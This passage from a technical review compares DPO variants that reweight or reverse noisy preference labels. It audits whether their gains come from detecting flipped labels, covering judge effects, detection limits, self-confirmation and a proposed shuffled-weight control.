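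In every column, the method with the largest gain is the one the paper proposed. Researchers know best how to set up their own method, and may put less effort into tuning the others. Liu and colleagues, for instance, examined several settings of CompassDPO on the same test prompts as in their main comparison. Results from groups that did not propose the method are better evidence. Dr. DPO and rDPO did well in the test by Liu and colleagues, and PLC-DPO did well in the one by Luo and colleagues, who used PLC-DPO's original code, data recipe and judge.

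Some of the test sets are also very small. Cho and colleagues used only the 80 Vicuna prompts to measure the effect of flipped labels on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Against plain DPO trained on the original labels, PLC-DPO won 65.6% of comparisons with 10% of labels flipped, 71.3% with 20% and 61.9% with 30%. It seems almost completely resistant to flips, though chance probably has a large influence on these numbers, since ROPO also did better at 20% than at 10%. In a separate test, PLC-DPO's win rate on Vicuna had a standard deviation of 7.0 points between seeds.

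In the larger test by Luo and colleagues, unlike the smaller one, PLC-DPO's win rate falls as the flip rate rises. Converting their one-epoch results to the same kind of baseline with the Bradley-Terry formula gives win rates of about 57% at a flip rate of 10%, 53% at 20% and 44% at 30%. The prompts and training data are not identical in the two tests, but a steady decline on 2,000 prompts is more credible than a flat win rate on 80.

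Sixteen of the 57 comparisons also use just 80 prompts each, including the one behind PLC-DPO's worst result of 41.2%. That figure has a standard error of more than 5 points, so the true figure may be 50% or higher. ROPO's worst result of 12.7% comes from 805 prompts and is far too low to be due to chance.

The judge also affects how large the gains look. Cho and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-evaluate some of the Qwen2.5-7B responses that the Skywork reward model had judged. PLC-DPO still came first, but its win rate on Vicuna fell from 76.9% to 61.3%. On 200 prompts from AlpacaEval 2, it won 56.8% of comparisons and ROPO won 56.5%, a difference of half a win.

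## Whether unequal weighting works by finding the bad pairs

A higher win rate does not prove that a method has found the mislabelled pairs. In the UltraFeedback experiment with injected flips, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO had the same average win rate, although PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance and RW-DPO's did so about twice as often as chance. Finding flipped labels probably accounts for only a small part of either method's gain.

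### Where the corrections fell

Luo and colleagues flipped the labels themselves, so they could check which pairs each method corrected. They measured a pair's correction as the weight a method moved from the recorded label to the opposite one. If a method spread its corrections at random, the share that fell on flipped pairs would equal the flip rate.

| Flip rate | PLC-DPO, average correction | PLC-DPO, share on flipped pairs | RW-DPO, average correction | RW-DPO, share on flipped pairs |
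|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 10% | 3% | 26% |
| 20% | 12% | 20% | 4% | 43% |
| 30% | 10% | 30% | 5% | 51% |

The two sets of figures come from different stages of training. The RW-DPO figures are the weights used during the second epoch. PLC-DPO does not store its weights, so Luo and colleagues recomputed them from the finished model, which had already trained on every flipped pair twice.

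Even RW-DPO missed most of the flipped pairs. It lowered the weight of 30 to 31% of them and 11 to 13% of the other pairs. About a quarter of the pairs it down-weighted were flipped when the flip rate was 10%, and half were when the flip rate was 30%.

A rough calculation suggests that even removing every flagged pair would explain little of RW-DPO's gain. At a flip rate of 30%, RW-DPO left flagged pairs with an average reliability of about 0.72, and so roughly 40% of their influence. Removing them completely would leave 21 flipped and 61 other pairs out of every 100, a flip rate of 26%. Going by plain DPO's results, that should raise the win rate from 34.5% to about 38%, but RW-DPO reached 55.1%. Flagged pairs have larger gradient coefficients than average, so removing them has more effect than their number suggests. With β at 0.01, though, the coefficients probably don't differ enough to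 explain a gap of 17 points.

In the simulations where only clear-cut comparisons could have flipped labels, the same method flagged 95% of the flips and only 0.8% of the clean pairs. PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flips but also 15% of the clean pairs, and it estimated the direction of the preferences less accurately. Precise detection can therefore help, but the margins of a small language model seem to contain too little information for it.

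### What else could explain the gain

Both methods also beat plain DPO by about 3 to 4 points without any injected flips, perhaps because they found errors already in UltraFeedback. The audit counts such errors as clean labels, so catching them makes the methods look less precise than they are. If 20% of the original labels were wrong and RW-DPO caught them as often as it caught injected flips, these errors would account for more than half of its apparent false alarms at a 10% flip rate.

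But natural errors don't fully explain the gap. Under the same assumptions, removing the flagged pairs at an injected flip rate of 30% would be like lowering that rate to about 21%, where plain DPO wins about 41% of comparisons. Pairwise accuracy also counts against this explanation, because a model trained on fewer wrong labels should order new pairs better. After two epochs on the original labels, RW-DPO's accuracy was 1.6 points lower than plain DPO's, and PLC-DPO's was 2.7 points lower. At a flip rate of 30%, both were more than 4 points lower.

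Restraining the margins to prevent overconfidence does not seem to explain why the corrections help. Conservative DPO restrains the margin of every pair, and it lowered the win rate. At a flip rate of 10%, it puts 10% of the weight on the opposite label of each pair and wins 43.9% of comparisons. PLC-DPO puts an average of 11% there and wins 53.7%. The way PLC-DPO distributes this weight across pairs must therefore matter, even if its corrections are unrelated to the flips. By design, it distributes the weight according to the margin. Luo and colleagues also note that reducing the weight of contradicted pairs makes the margins larger in the next fit.

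That side effect may be a better explanation. Pairs that contradict the model hold it back, so giving them less weight lets it move further in the direction it has already taken. Random flips acted mainly like shorter training in this experiment, and faster movement would offset that even if the method couldn't tell flipped labels from clean ones. Faster movement would also explain why the method helped when no flips were added and why its lead was especially large after one epoch. It could explain the lower accuracy too, if the model exaggerates broad preferences it learned early and neglects finer ones. Measuring how far each model moved from its reference would help to test this.

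Finally, the judge may be biased towards the kind of response that these methods produce. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the original labels and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate single responses on a scale of 1 to 10. Plain DPO averaged 5.59 on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.60 on Vicuna, while PLC-DPO averaged 5.80 and 6.90. There was therefore still an improvement with a judge from a different developer, but it was small. Nobody has repeated this check on the models trained with flipped labels, where the gains are largest.

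### PLC-DPO's own diagnostics

Cho and colleagues report much better detection than the audit suggests. They measure it by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a higher flip score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 20% of the labels flipped, PLC-DPO's AUROC was 0.731, and its average flip score was 0.473 on flipped pairs and 0.197 on the rest. If corrections were proportional to these scores, 38% of them would fall on flipped pairs, almost twice the share in the audit.

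Both results can be right because they come from different points in training. Cho and colleagues accumulated the scores during training, before the model had learned the pairs. Luo and colleagues used the model after two epochs, by which time it may have fitted the wrong labels. Its accuracy on new pairs supports this explanation. At a flip rate of 20%, the finished PLC-DPO model ordered 62.7% of held-out pairs correctly, so on unseen pairs it should disagree with about 63% of flipped labels and only 37% of correct ones. On the training pairs, its corrections no longer reflected this difference. The audit therefore probably understates how well PLC-DPO targeted flips during training. It is still surprising that the results matched chance almost exactly at all three flip rates, and explaining this would require weights recorded during training.

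PLC-DPO's flip scores also did less well in another test. Cho and colleagues flipped labels on pairs they call hard, without defining the term, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the result. The AUROC for detecting flipped pairs was 0.29 at a flip rate of 5%, 0.37 at 10%, 0.49 at 20% and 0.59 at 30%. An AUROC below 0.5 means that flipped pairs tend to get lower flip scores than unflipped ones. At a flip rate of 30%, PLC-DPO rated half of all pairs as more likely flipped than clean or tied.

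Cho and colleagues checked 8,000 held-out pairs with a Skywork reward model. The flip score predicted whether that model would disagree with the label, with an AUROC of 0.779. They call the reward model independent, but it comes from the same family as their judge. PLC-DPO could therefore be finding wrong labels or favouring responses that its judge rates highly.

They tested which parts of the method matter by training Qwen2.5-1.5B for one epoch on the original UltraFeedback labels and comparing each version of the method with plain DPO.

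| Version of PLC-DPO | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0% |
| Without the tie state | 57.6% |
| Without running standardisation of the margins | 57.5% |
| Lower weights only, no correction | 53.4% |
| Without reversal | 51.6% |
| Without warm-up and the confidence limit | 48.9% |

Reversing labels seems to contribute much more than lowering weights alone. But no labels were deliberately flipped in the experiment, so it can't show that the reversed labels were wrong. Reversing a label that conflicts with the model's ranking would push the model further in its current direction even if the label was correct. RW-DPO later reached similar win rates without reversing any labels.

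The averages cover only four of the seven test sets. Cho and colleagues chose those four because the full method showed the clearest trend on them. The full method averaged 54.2% across all seven and lost to plain DPO on MT-Bench (42.5%) and HH-RLHF (45.8%).

### Weights from a separate network

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) provide a third audit in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. Their method trains a small network to assign the weights. They translate prompts into Chinese and back, and adjust the network so that the language model prefers the same response to both versions of a prompt.

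They trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, for one epoch on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-5.1 then compared this model's responses to 800 prompts with those from a model trained with plain DPO. The fifth column of the table is calculated from the two average weights.

| Data | Flip rate | Average weight, unflipped | Average weight, flipped | Flipped pairs' share of total weight | Win rate |
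|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% | 61.6% |
| Summaries | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% | 61.1% |
| Summaries | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% | 61.1% |
| Dialogues | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% | 65.1% |
| Dialogues | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% | 74.0% |
| Dialogues | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% | 40.6% |

(The judge could declare a tie. In the last row, wins still exceeded losses by 24 percentage points.)

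The network clearly detected some of the flips, especially among the summaries at a flip rate of 20%, where it halved the influence of flipped pairs. In the last row it barely distinguished flipped pairs from the rest, and the win rate was the lowest of the six, as we would expect if detection mattered. On the summaries, however, the win rate stayed the same while detection became much worse, and the highest of the six win rates came with only a modest reduction in the influence of flipped pairs. Plain DPO probably got worse as the flip rate rose, so a steady win rate could hide a decline in the new method too.

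Qu and colleagues also tried a fixed formula that sets the weight to σ(m), the model's probability for the label. Compared with this formula, win rates with learned weights were between 0.4 points lower and 11.8 points higher. The difference was under 4 points in three of the six settings, so a simple rule based on the margin provides much of the benefit.

### How much one label can reveal

Even a perfect model could not identify every flipped label. Suppose we know that the true margin between two responses is d, and want to decide from a single label whether it was flipped. A label that contradicts the margin may be a flip or an honest minority vote. Luo and colleagues prove that if flipped and clean labels are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

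1 / (1 + exp|d|)

This is 50% at a margin of 0, 27% at 1 and 5% at 3. Ambiguous pairs are therefore the hardest to judge, and the label on a perfectly even pair contains no evidence.

Flips are usually less common than clean labels, which makes it harder to conclude that a particular label is flipped. At a flip rate ε of 10% and a true margin of 1, only 23% of the labels that contradict the majority are flips. A contradicting label is more likely to be flipped than clean only when the margin exceeds log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 2.2 at this flip rate.

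Finding every flipped label is harder still. Luo and colleagues show that it requires margins of about the natural logarithm of the number of pairs. For 20,000 pairs that is about 10, so fewer than one judge in 20,000 would disagree with the majority. Real methods must also use the model's estimated margins instead of the true ones.

PLC-DPO's results on tied pairs show how difficult it is to identify ambiguous pairs in practice. Cho and colleagues used a model trained on the original UltraFeedback labels to score a set in which 30% of the pairs had equally rated responses. The tie score identified those pairs with an AUROC of 0.619, slightly below the flip score's 0.659. On MultiPref, the average tie score was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they disagreed and 0.100 when most called a tie. These averages are in the right order, but the differences are too small to identify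 individual ambiguous pairs.

### When a model confirms its own mistakes

Methods that weight pairs by the model's own margins can make its mistakes permanent. If a model learns early in training to prefer longer answers, it will misrank pairs in which the shorter answer is correctly labelled as better. The method then gives those pairs less weight, so they do less to correct the model. Researchers call this self-confirmation. Difficult pairs are most at risk, because the model gets them wrong at first even when their labels are right.

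Luo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model that treats every label as correct fits the data as well as a model with the opposite preferences that treats every label as wrong. RW-DPO avoids the second solution because it starts from plain DPO and penalises treating labels as wrong. If the starting model is biased, it can stay biased.

Minority views face a similar risk. If 60% of judges prefer short answers, plain DPO with enough labels would learn a preference probability of 60%. If a method cut the minority's labels to 27% of their weight, as RW-DPO does to some contradicted pairs, the model would learn 85%. This is only an argument so far, because the audits used random flips, which don't reflect any group's views and so can't show what happens to minorities.

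A warm-up with plain DPO gives the model time to learn before its margins affect the pairs' weights. Removing both the warm-up and the confidence limit lowered PLC-DPO's win rate to 48.9%, but the missing warm-up alone may not explain the drop. When Cho and colleagues varied only the warm-up's length on Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate was 57.9% with no warm-up, 58.3% at the default of 7% of training, 64.4% at 15% and 59.1% at 30%. With 20% of labels flipped, extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% raised the win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.731 to 0.734. The longer warm-up may therefore help for reasons other than better detection.

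A second epoch makes RW-DPO's margins more informative. Across flip rates, the share of its flagged pairs that were flipped rose from 17–42% after one epoch to 24–50% after two. The one-epoch runs also used a lower cut, which flags milder contradictions, so the extra training may not explain the whole increase. More training also gives the model more time to memorise wrong labels.

Outside information could break the loop, but the one direct comparison showed no consistent benefit. Qu and colleagues trained the same weighting network with a small set of correctly labelled pairs instead of the translated prompts. Compared with the translated prompts, the correctly labelled pairs raised the win rate in two of six settings, by at most 1.5 points, and lowered it in the other four, by up to 8.9 points. Qu and colleagues suggest that the small set may not have represented the full range of preferences.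 Using scores from an outside reward model would also introduce that model's biases.

Repeated labels address the problem most directly, because they show how divided the judges are without relying on the model. If 73% of judges prefer one response, a single judge will pick the other 27% of the time, and a majority of five judges will do so 12% of the time. Luo and colleagues point out that a label's reliability, if it lies between 0 and 1, can't be estimated consistently from one label without further assumptions. None of these three groups trained a model on repeated labels, so the case for them is so far mathematical.

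### The missing control

The most direct test of whether finding the bad pairs matters is to assign the same weights to pairs at random. Researchers would run RW-DPO and record the weights in every batch, then train a second model on the same batches with each batch's weights shuffled among its pairs. Both models would get the same amount of down-weighting at the same points in training, but in the second, the choice of which pairs to down-weight would be unrelated to their labels.

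If the shuffled run also won about 55% of comparisons at a flip rate of 30%, it wouldn't matter which pairs the method picked, whereas a drop to plain DPO's 34.5% would mean the gain depends on that choice. But shuffling also breaks the link between the weights and the margins, so a drop wouldn't show whether the method works by weakening flipped pairs or any pair that contradicts the model.

One more run could distinguish between these two explanations. The researchers know which labels they flipped, so they could give every flipped pair full weight and apply the same amount of down-weighting to unflipped pairs with similar margins. The method would depend on finding flips if the gain disappeared, but if the gain remained, the method would work by letting the model move further towards the preferences it already has.

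Luo and colleagues report that a two-epoch run takes about 5.4 hours on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Running the shuffled control with three seeds at each of their four flip rates would take about 65 hours on that card.
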